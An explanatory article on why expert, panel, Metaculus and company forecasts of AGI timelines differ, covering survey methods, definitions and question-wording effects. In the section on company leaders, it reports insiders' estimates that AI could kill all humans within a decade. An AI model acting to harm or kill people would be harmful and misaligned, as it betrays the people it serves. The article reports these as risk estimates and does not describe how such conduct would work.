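# Why expert and online forecasts of AGI timelines diverge, and how communities shape confidence in short timelines

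## What an AGI forecast states and who makes them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, professional forecasters, company executives and bloggers all publish predictions of when it will arrive, and their predictions differ by decades. In spring 2026, the median expert on a large standing panel expected AGI by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That November, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project expected AI to take over AI research in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

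Automating AI research is a narrower milestone than AGI, so some of this gap comes from people predicting different things, but much of it remains after accounting for that. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Language models largely drafted their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and researchers checked it.

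### A spread of probability over dates

A "timeline", in this field, is a forecast of when AGI or some other named milestone will arrive. A careful forecaster doesn't hold a single date. She holds a probability for each year, plus some probability that the milestone never arrives, and the whole lot adds up to 100%. Here is an invented forecaster, writing at the end of 2027:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
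|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 15% | 15% |
| 2029 | 12% | 27% |
| 2030 | 10% | 37% |
| 2031 | 8% | 45% |
| 2032 | 6% | 51% |
| Later, or never | 49% | |

The right-hand column gives the cumulative chance that AGI arrives by each year. The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028, provided no later year has more than a 15% chance. The median is the year when the cumulative chance reaches 50%, here 2032. The first and third quartiles are the years when it reaches 25% and 75%. The first is 2029, and the third is somewhere in the bottom row, which could mean 2040 or 2090.

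Three journalists could accurately report this person's forecast under three different headlines: "AGI most likely in 2028", "Forecaster expects AGI by 2032", and "Almost even odds that AGI is more than five years away". The first is the easiest to misread, because the forecaster also gives an 85% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2028.

This lopsided shape is common because forecast dates can't be earlier than the present, while the late side of the distribution can extend for a century. The AI Futures Project gave another reason in a comment thread on its blog. In its model, growth in computing power and the research workforce slows over time, so if AGI doesn't come early, the remaining probability is spread over many years. The mode of such a distribution comes before the median, sometimes by years.

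The confusion has already happened in public. The group's best-known work is the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. That same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus announced in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the forecast had slipped. The group's estimates had moved later, but 2027 had never been their median, though the title made that reading understandable. In April 2026, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) still put "that prophesied AGI moment" one year away.

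Forecasters rarely report a mean date. A mean depends heavily on the far tail, and it is not finite for anyone who allows some chance of "never". *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, respondents gave a mean answer of about 784,000 years, although 85% of them answered 200 or less.

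Many published dates also carry a condition. Suppose that 20 of the 49 points in the bottom row stand for "not this century", and that an interviewer asks for a date *assuming* AGI arrives this century. The forecaster divides every remaining probability by 0.8. Her running total reaches 46% in 2030 and 56% in 2031, so her median moves a year earlier even though her beliefs haven't changed. Both forecasts at the top of this section are conditional. The panel's 2050 date assumes arrival before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely, and the AI Futures Project's 2027 date assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development.

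### How each kind of forecaster gets a number

The largest surveys go to published researchers. AI Impacts, a research group, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). For the 2024 round, it wrote to people who had published in 2023 in six leading venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2023 round had 2,778 participants.

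According to Adamczewski, the organizers of these surveys ask half the respondents for the number of years until a milestone is 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and ask the other half how likely it is within, say, 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore supplies only three points, and analysts fit a smooth curve to them. They then take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each calendar year. The headline forecast is the year in which this averaged curve crosses 50%.

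The result therefore depends partly on how the analysts average the responses. If two respondents give a milestone probabilities of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the first had said 0.1% instead, the mean would fall only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%. Which method is better depends on whether the respondent who said 0.1% knew something or was overconfident, and there is no way to tell from the survey data. Adamczewski uses the median response, with very low confidence that it improves on the mean. He is much more confident that nobody should summarize the survey by its median year alone, and suggests giving at least two points on the curve.

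A repeated panel surveys the same people over time, which makes it possible to see whether they change their minds. When results differ between one-off surveys, the cause may be that different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) polls AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, skilled forecasters and members of the public in regular waves. By the eighth wave, the institute could compare the answers of 264 experts and forecasters with those they had given nine months earlier.

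Any group curve, from a survey or a panel, combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each accounts for roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts across the panel's questions. A wide spread therefore doesn't show that the individual experts are unsure, because very confident people who disagree with one another can produce the same curve.

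Superforecasters are generalists chosen for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. They forecast by judgment, often after long argument. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, they debated AI and other dangers with subject experts for months, and the two groups still disagreed substantially.

Metaculus is a forecasting platform where anyone can sign up and submit predictions, which it combines into a community forecast. Its main AGI question had nearly 2,000 responses when 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups of forecasters in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Users can respond to a new AI model within hours, whereas ESPAI's 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

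Prediction markets produce forecasts from prices instead of polls. A contract might pay $1 if AGI arrives by a set date. If it trades at 30 cents, traders are in effect giving the event about a 30% chance. This works less well for distant dates. Suppose a trader at the end of 2026 thinks the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 is 40%. Buying at 30 cents gives her an expected gain of a third, but over fourteen years that is about 2% a year, and she could earn as much elsewhere without the risk. So she may not buy, which would leave the price at a level she thinks is too low. Sarma and colleagues add that long-dated markets have so little trading that a rich participant can move the price.

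Small modelling groups start from a measured trend and work out when it will cross a threshold. The AI Futures Project tries to date the "Automated Coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of its methods, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call their favorite, uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at these companies. They estimate how fast uplift minus one doubles, and extrapolate. If uplift is *U* today, the threshold is *U\** and the doubling time is *d*, then the wait is

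*d* × log₂[(*U\** − 1) / (*U* − 1)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that uplift is 1.5, the threshold is 5, and the uplift above 1 doubles every six months. Reaching the threshold then takes three doublings, or eighteen months. With a threshold of 9, it takes two years. The arithmetic is exact, but the threshold is an estimate. By November the group was running several such extrapolations alongside a fuller model. Their central dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. The group then gave overall forecasts based on all of these results and their own judgment.

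Company leaders mostly don't give distributions. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". Taken literally, that describes only the early edge of his distribution and is compatible with almost any median. Sam Altman of OpenAI has spoken of superintelligence within "thousands of days", which could mean five and a half years (two thousand days) or nearly fourteen (five thousand). Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* quotes the phrase among the reasons people expect AGI soon.

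Commentators on blogs, forums and social media usually start from someone else's forecast. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reviewed the AI Futures Project's new forecast and put the chance of its 2027 milestone below 50%, though "not so far under". A LessWrong commenter, responding to a copy of the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), placed their own medians between those of two of the update's authors, then decided this wasn't accurate and said their views weren't very stable on reflection. Not all online commentators expect AGI soon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that the popular trend charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work.

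### "Expert" and "online" are not two camps

Expert and online forecasters overlap. *AI 2027* has five authors, including a former OpenAI researcher (Daniel Kokotajlo), the top-ranked forecaster on RAND's all-time leaderboard (Eli Lifland, who has also done research on AI robustness) and a well-known blogger (Scott Alexander). They published it on their own website. Lifland also helped lead Samotsvety, a team of successful superforecasters, so treating "superforecasters" and "the AI 2027 people" as independent sources partly counts him twice. Metaculus lets anyone forecast, including AI researchers. Even the Forecasting Research Institute, as established an institution as the field has, announces its panel results on Substack. Sarma and colleagues found that the forecasting literature appears mostly on blogs, forums and platforms and seldom in indexed journals, so excluding everything published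 online would exclude most of the detailed models.

It is more useful to ask what forecasters know than where they publish, and at least three kinds of knowledge are relevant to AGI timelines. People who build AI know what the systems can do and what is likely to work next, and those at the leading companies see models before anyone else does. But as 80,000 Hours points out, a researcher can build a career on one family of algorithms without thinking hard about the pace of the whole field. Builders also disagree among themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 and found the academics more skeptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies. The sample is too small to show how wide that split is, but the disagreement means that general claims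 about what AI experts think can mislead.

Forecasting is a separate skill that involves knowing how often surprising events happen and giving probabilities that honestly reflect one's uncertainty. Economists bring a third kind of knowledge, about how long firms take to reorganize around a new technology. Factories in the United States, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electricity. This knowledge matters a great deal for forecasting AI's effect on jobs, but much less for forecasting when a capable system will first exist in a laboratory.

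None of the three has a proven record on AGI. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 70% against hundreds of days, but AGI will arrive at most once, and even then the result will be weaker evidence of forecasting skill than people expect. If it arrives in 2031, the forecaster in the table will have given that year 8%, while a rival with a longer timeline might have given it 2%. That outcome would favor the first forecaster by four to one, as strongly as two heads in a row favor a two-headed coin over a fair one.

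Several of these groups do well on shorter-range questions, which can partly substitute for the missing record, but it is unknown whether that skill carries over to long-range forecasts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, cautions that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such long periods before. 80,000 Hours judged none of the forecasts from its five groups especially reliable, and concluded that expert opinion can neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

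## What each group predicts

Recent median forecasts from seven groups range from 2027 to 2050. The "AI safety leaders" in the table are 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to human survival. Cybernews, a news site, polled researchers who had written or contributed to AI papers. The last column gives the dates by which each group sees a 25% and a 75% chance of the milestone, where available.

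| Group | Asked | People | Milestone | Median | 25% and 75% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | At least 264, including the superforecasters | AI on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the tasks in every desk job | 2050, if before 2100 | 2039 and 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | See above | Same | 2047, if before 2100 | — |
| ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | — |
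| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | AI that could take over more than 90% of 2025 job roles, physical ones included | 2033 | 2030 (25% only) |
| Metaculus users | October 2026 | About 1,900 | First "general" AI system | November 2030 | March 2028 and October 2036 |
| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | 103 | AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 3 to 5 years away | — |
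| Metaculus users | October 2026 | About 1,800 | First "weakly general" AI system | September 2027 | September 2026 and November 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 6 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | — |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 6 | A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down | — |

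### Broad panels of experts and forecasters

LEAP's dates are the latest, partly because the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists for the year in which more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. Under the institute's definition, a company must sell the system, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. If a company built a capable enough system in 2035, met both conditions in 2036 and convinced most of the panel a year later, the right answer would be 2037.

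The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so multiplying each probability by 0.8 gives a rough unconditional forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between the last two points puts the 50% date at about 2057. These figures are approximate because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Still, LEAP's published date is several years too early for a direct comparison with surveys that don't set this condition. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, so their conditional median of 2047 corresponds to a roughly 40% unconditional chance by that year.

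The researchers surveyed for ESPAI gave 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The results came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, so their forecasts don't reflect anything companies released in 2025 or 2026. The median forecast for automating every occupation was 2098, according to Portfolio.

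ESPAI's date is eight years earlier than LEAP's, although two differences between the surveys should have made it later. HLMI is a harder standard than LEAP's AGI because "every task" includes physical work, and ESPAI's researchers answered 16 months earlier, when AI was weaker. LEAP's requirements about sale, price and agreement might account for a few of the eight years. The rest probably comes from how the organizers combined the answers and from who took part, since LEAP's experts aren't all AI researchers. Large, careful surveys can evidently differ this much from each other, not only from the forecasts of AI companies and safety organizations.

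### Metaculus and a small autumn poll

Metaculus has separate questions for the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one, which has to pass harder tests. In late October 2026, the median forecasts were September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one. The site shows a range beside each median, normally the middle half of the combined forecast.

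For the weaker milestone, that range started on 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system would turn out to qualify. Others may not have updated their answers, so the community forecast doesn't necessarily reflect the current opinions of all 1,800 contributors.

Metaculus users also predict how many months will separate a weakly general system from a superintelligent one, and their median is 28. Counting 28 months from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the site's median date for the first general system. But only 357 people answered the question about the gap, and adding medians doesn't generally give the median of the total. The three numbers are better read as separate forecasts than as a single timeline.

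The Cybernews poll ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the researchers said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. That adds up to 46.6% within two years and 66% within five, so the median answer was three to five years, or roughly 2029 to 2031. Only 3.9% said AGI is impossible.

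These answers are much earlier than ESPAI's, but the poll had 103 respondents and asked them to choose a time bracket instead of giving probabilities. Its definition of AGI was also loose. Some people think current models can already do "a wide range" of intellectual tasks, hence the 22.3% who said that AGI exists. Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile, since 23 people said that AGI exists but only 20 firmly said that current methods are sufficient to reach it. The poll is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, but better evidence that a fair number of published researchers no longer think it is decades away.

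### AI safety leaders and the AI Futures Project

The safety leaders' median of 2033 is for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than humans, whether or not employers had adopted it. Many of those roles are physical. Several respondents said they gave later dates for this reason, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

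Half of the 59 medians were between 2031 and 2036, and all were between 2027 and 2045. Even the latest was earlier than the date given by the median superforecaster or the median expert on LEAP.

That range doesn't show how sure each leader is, but another survey question helps. Asked when AGI would be 25% likely, 48 of the leaders gave a median of 2030, three years before their 50% date. For LEAP's experts, the corresponding gap is eleven years (2039 to 2050). Because the safety leaders expect a much shorter wait, they have less room for uncertainty, so their smaller gap doesn't by itself show that they are more confident. Counting from 2026, they reach 25% after four years and 50% after seven, so the first wait is 57% of the second. For LEAP's experts, the waits are 13 and 24 years, so the first is 54% of the second. On this measure, the two groups are about equally uncertain, at least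 about the early half of their forecasts.

The AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for a "superhuman AI researcher", the milestone in the last row of the table. Lifland and colleagues also forecast a milestone closer to AGI, "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning systems that are better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. Their individual estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

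LEAP's experts, by contrast, give AGI a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, on the unconditional estimate above. Their standard for ability is lower, since a system only has to beat the 90th-percentile professional and can fail on a tenth of the tasks. LEAP does require a product on sale at a reasonable price, and the AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown, but neither seems likely to account for a difference this large, so the two groups disagree about what will happen.

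### What company leaders have said

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, a claim that would be hard to disprove in any year. The AFP reporter Tom Barfield quoted him the following month and added that many researchers regarded such claims as marketing.

The statements from autumn 2026 are more specific, though they concern AI research and not AGI as a whole. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he wrote that the company's internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could extend into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

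Later that month Pachocki joined 21 other researchers in a paper on the same subject. The group included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Korean reporter 정 (2026) writes in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협* that they judged AI could automate most complex AI research projects within two years, by autumn 2028, including ones that now take people months. The word "could" leaves open how likely they think this is, but the forecast has a specific milestone and deadline, so people will be able to check it.

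Other insiders have given dates indirectly, by talking about risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. This implies at least a 10% chance that AI capable of doing so will exist by 2036. His estimate is barely compatible with LEAP's timeline, and only if he thinks most early arrivals of AGI would end in extinction. His timeline is therefore probably shorter than LEAP's, though we can't tell from his statement by how much.

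Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month after working there and at OpenAI, went further, writing that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also reports his view that many OpenAI staff had not deeply absorbed the stakes. This is one former employee's impression of his colleagues. It suggests that short timelines are common inside these companies, but it doesn't give a median forecast.

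### Skeptics and their reasons

Doubts about short timelines come from academics, executives and bloggers. The largest recorded group comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, zohaibahd reports that 76% of the 475 respondents thought adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey accompanied a panel of 24 researchers who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The Decoder lists their reasons: current systems struggle to plan over long periods, can't keep learning after training, and lack anything like a person's memory of particular events. The panel also found gaps in how these systems reason about cause and effect and deal with the physical world.

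News reports often treat the 76% as a forecast of distant AGI, but it is an opinion about one method. Someone can doubt that scaling will be enough and still expect another method to work soon. The Cybernews poll happens to show that some researchers do hold this combination of views. In that poll, 54 of the 103 respondents said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and 68 said that it exists already or will arrive within five years. Those figures add up to 122, so at least 19 people must have said both. The share who thought a breakthrough was necessary rose to 69.6% when the question was about superintelligence, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

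Some executives are skeptical too. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, has compared the excitement over AGI to hypnosis. Gizmodo also counts Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as a non-believer because he called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd". His remark is weaker evidence of disbelief, since he could think the goal absurd and still expect someone to reach it.

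Naam, one of the online skeptics, disputes the popular trend charts, and his argument implies later dates than they suggest. Even the forecasters best known for short timelines give some probability to very distant dates. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave an 80% range of 2027 to 2195 for superintelligence, and his colleague Eli Lifland gave a range of 2028 to 2165. Each of them therefore saw a one-in-ten chance that it would take more than a century.

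It is difficult to say afterwards whether skeptics or company leaders were right. Skeptics tend to give reasons for their view without giving a date. One who thinks that AGI needs better memory and planning could expect it in 2035 or in 2100, and would sound much the same in an interview. Company leaders tend to give a date but don't say how likely they think it is.

### How the forecasts have moved

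ESPAI has the longest record of these groups, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each round.

| Survey round | Respondents | Median date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The last two columns show the forecast date and the wait until that date. A forecaster who learns nothing surprising will keep the same date, and the wait will shrink by a year every year. That is nearly what happened between 2016 and 2022, when the date moved by only two years. It then jumped twelve years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period in which ChatGPT came out, and another five in the next round. A change of wording can't explain the twelve-year jump, because the questions stayed nearly identical from 2016 to 2023, according to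 AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The mix of respondents did change, so some of the movement may come from different people answering.

Metaculus users shortened their timelines earlier and by more. 80,000 Hours noted in early 2025 that their average forecast for general AI had fallen in four years from about 50 years away to about five. That implied a date of about 2030, and the median forecast in October 2026 was still 2030, despite nearly two years of new models.

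LEAP has no earlier AGI date to compare with 2050, but it repeated a question about AI's impact. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards; level 8, of the century, like electricity; and level 9, of the millennium, like agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are modest, and 74% of the participants ended up within one level of their first answer. Another 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

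The AI Futures Project is the main exception to the general shortening, because its estimates moved later during 2025 before moving earlier again. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, whose timeline was the shortest in the group, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Less than three months later, all of the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, mainly because of new estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI research. That moved Kokotajlo's estimate at least a year earlier. ESPAI's median moved further, but that took years.

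Some people have revised their forecasts by much more than this. Bengio, a Turing Award winner who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in a TED talk that "we" had expected AI to take "decades or centuries", and that it might now be just a few years away.

### Where the widest gap lies

Subject experts and superforecasters were far apart in the 2022 tournament, but on LEAP they nearly agree. Their median forecasts for AGI are three years apart, and the difference between them on Silver's scale has fallen from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. The gap narrowed because superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts did, and on some questions superforecasters now expect faster progress. For example, when asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate, superforecasters said 2028, experts said 2030, and the public said 2037.

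The biggest differences are now between broad panels like these and people who work closely with frontier AI or on AI safety. LEAP's experts give a date 17 years later than the safety leaders do, and the gap with the AI Futures Project is even larger. Portfolio reports that the median LEAP expert also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The groups differ in how likely they think an early arrival is, but very few of those surveyed rule it out. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, when the median was still 2047, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

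But researchers at the frontier don't all agree. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and although 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, the group disagreed on basic questions about timelines.

Metaculus fits the pattern even less well. Most of its users presumably don't work at AI companies, yet its median for general AI is November 2030, earlier than the safety leaders' 2033. LEAP's superforecasters are also mostly outsiders, but their median is 2047. If closeness to the AI companies were all that mattered, these two groups' medians should be close, not 17 years apart. Differences between the questions could account for some of the gap, and so could the kind of person who chooses to answer an AGI question on a public website.

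## How definitions and question wording change the answer

Forecasters can expect the same future and still give different dates for AGI. For example, they might all expect that in 2028, an AI company would rather keep its AI researchers than its human ones. In 2030, the company builds a system that can do any desk job, and in 2032 it sells that system at a price employers can afford. Most experts agree in 2033 that the system is AGI. Robots don't do physical work better and more cheaply than people until 2040. A forecaster could give any of these five dates, depending on how the question defines AGI.

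### What each definition requires

Those dates are invented, but published forecasts use milestones much like these:

| Milestone | What AI has to do | Robotics? | Low cost? | Deployment? | Public recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (ESPAI) | Every task, better than human workers | Yes | Yes, cheaper than people | No | No |
| Full automation of labor (ESPAI) | Every occupation, better than human workers | Yes | Yes, cheaper than people | No | No |
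| AGI (LEAP) | Beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk job | No | At most five times the human cost | It has to be on sale | Most of the panel has to agree |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Pass four tests | No | No | No | A public announcement |
| General AI (Metaculus) | Pass four harder tests | Yes | No | No | A public announcement |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | Be worth more to a company than the best human researchers | No | Not stated | Inside one company | No |
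| AI that can do all white-collar work | Every desk job | No | Not stated | No | No |

Cost and deployment conditions can change whether a system qualifies. A system that did every desk job at three times the cost of a human professional could count as AGI under LEAP's definition, but it would be too expensive to count as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A much cheaper system that a company kept for its own use would not meet LEAP's definition.

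Metaculus defines general AI by tests, which avoids arguments about what counts as a job. For weakly general AI, a single system has to pass a Turing test, solve puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, do well on the math section of the SAT and explore the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. General AI requires a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, exam questions in many subjects, programming problems from job interviews, and assembling a model car from its instructions. An AI could pass all of these and still be bad at a job such as accounting, or be excellent at the job and not count because nobody had run it through the tests.

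Wording can vary even within one announcement. The Forecasting Research Institute's post gives the LEAP definition shown in the table, but a footnote describes the milestone as a commercial system that outperforms "top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in a field is much harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile.

Some forecasters give separate dates for what AI can do and for what people use it for. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defines AGI in *My AI Opinions* as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. He then gives even odds that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that. If asked when AI would "take over office work", he could answer the mid-2030s or the mid-2040s, depending on whether he thought the question was about AI's ability to do the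 work or its actual use.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

The best evidence that wording matters comes from ESPAI. In the 2024 round, the median date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation of labor. These dates are hard to reconcile because occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Sandkühler and colleagues, reporting on the 2023 round, write that reaching HLMI seems to imply that full automation either has already arrived or is close.

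This gap doesn't mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves, because *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some participants about HLMI and others about full automation. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts assigns question versions at random, and the other survey rounds are very similar. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the full automation question. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have had about the same opinions on average, so a gap this large must come from the questions. Skipped questions can't explain it either, since on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

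The gap has appeared in every round:

| Round | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap in years | Ratio of the two waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap has narrowed since 2022, but only because researchers now expect both milestones sooner. The ratio of the wait for full automation to the wait for HLMI, shown in the last column, has risen in every round. By this measure, researchers' answers to the two questions are less consistent than they were in 2016.

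The statistics behind the headline dates aren't responsible, because the gap is just as obvious in the raw answers. These are the median responses from 2023, which Adamczewski tabulates:

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until a 50% chance? | 20 | 70 |
| What is the chance within 10 years? | 10% | 0% |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
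| What is the chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation)? | 50% | 10% |

Sandkühler and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. One difference they point out between the questions is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People forecasting full automation could therefore allow for wars or other disasters, which would make their dates later.

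When Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis, HLMI was 80% likely by 2110 and full automation was 50% likely by the same year. If the two milestones are the same event and disruption explains the gap, disruption would need a 37.5% chance of delaying automation past 2110 to reduce 80% to 50%. It would need at least a 60% chance of delaying automation past 2051, because full automation was only 20% likely by then and HLMI was already more than 50% likely. Few of the researchers are likely to have had disruption that severe in mind.

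The other difference is what people were asked beforehand. People in the full-automation group first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. The organizers then asked them to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to forecast when that would happen, before asking about full automation. They therefore had a specific, difficult job in mind, whereas someone who reads "every task" may think of a typical task. This explanation seems plausible enough to take seriously, but testing it would take an experiment that asks about full automation of occupations without the earlier questions.

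Respondents may also have ignored the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption" and forecast when machines will replace people. The blogger Zvi raises a version of this in *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, asking whether researchers really expect AI that does everything better than humans to sit unused for generations. Sarma and colleagues misread the question in their review of the forecasting literature, describing full automation as requiring "economic deployment", which the question explicitly excludes. A researcher hurrying through a survey could make the same mistake. However, AI Impacts tested its questions by having people talk through their answers aloud, which should have caught some misunderstandings.

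People may be more cautious about jobs than about abilities. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic staff, the figures were 91% and just over half. These answers are consistent, since an AI could make a great discovery in chemistry and still be unable to do a nurse's job. But they also fit the idea that people become more skeptical when they picture a job they know well.

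No experiment has tested these explanations, so it is unclear which date better represents what researchers believe. In 2023, the organizers also asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had progressed during their careers, and projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This is weak support for the HLMI date, because the projection ignores any acceleration and treats each area separately.

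Readers mostly hear about the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only the HLMI forecast, and one gave both. He prefers to treat the questions as two versions of one question and pool the answers, which gives a median of 2073. Pooling makes it harder for people to choose whichever date suits them, but the two groups answered very differently, and neither group's answers center on 2073.

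### Asking for a year or for a probability

A smaller change in wording, asking for years instead of probabilities, also moves the date. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who gave years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away (2040), while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away (2057). The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two. The gap suggests that respondents didn't have a settled forecast in mind.

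Wording also changes the answers to much narrower questions. When asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople, about 85% of researchers said 2043 or earlier. When others were asked for the probability of this happening by 2043, only about half said 50% or more. Sandkühler and colleagues report that asking for probabilities has produced later dates in every round since 2016.

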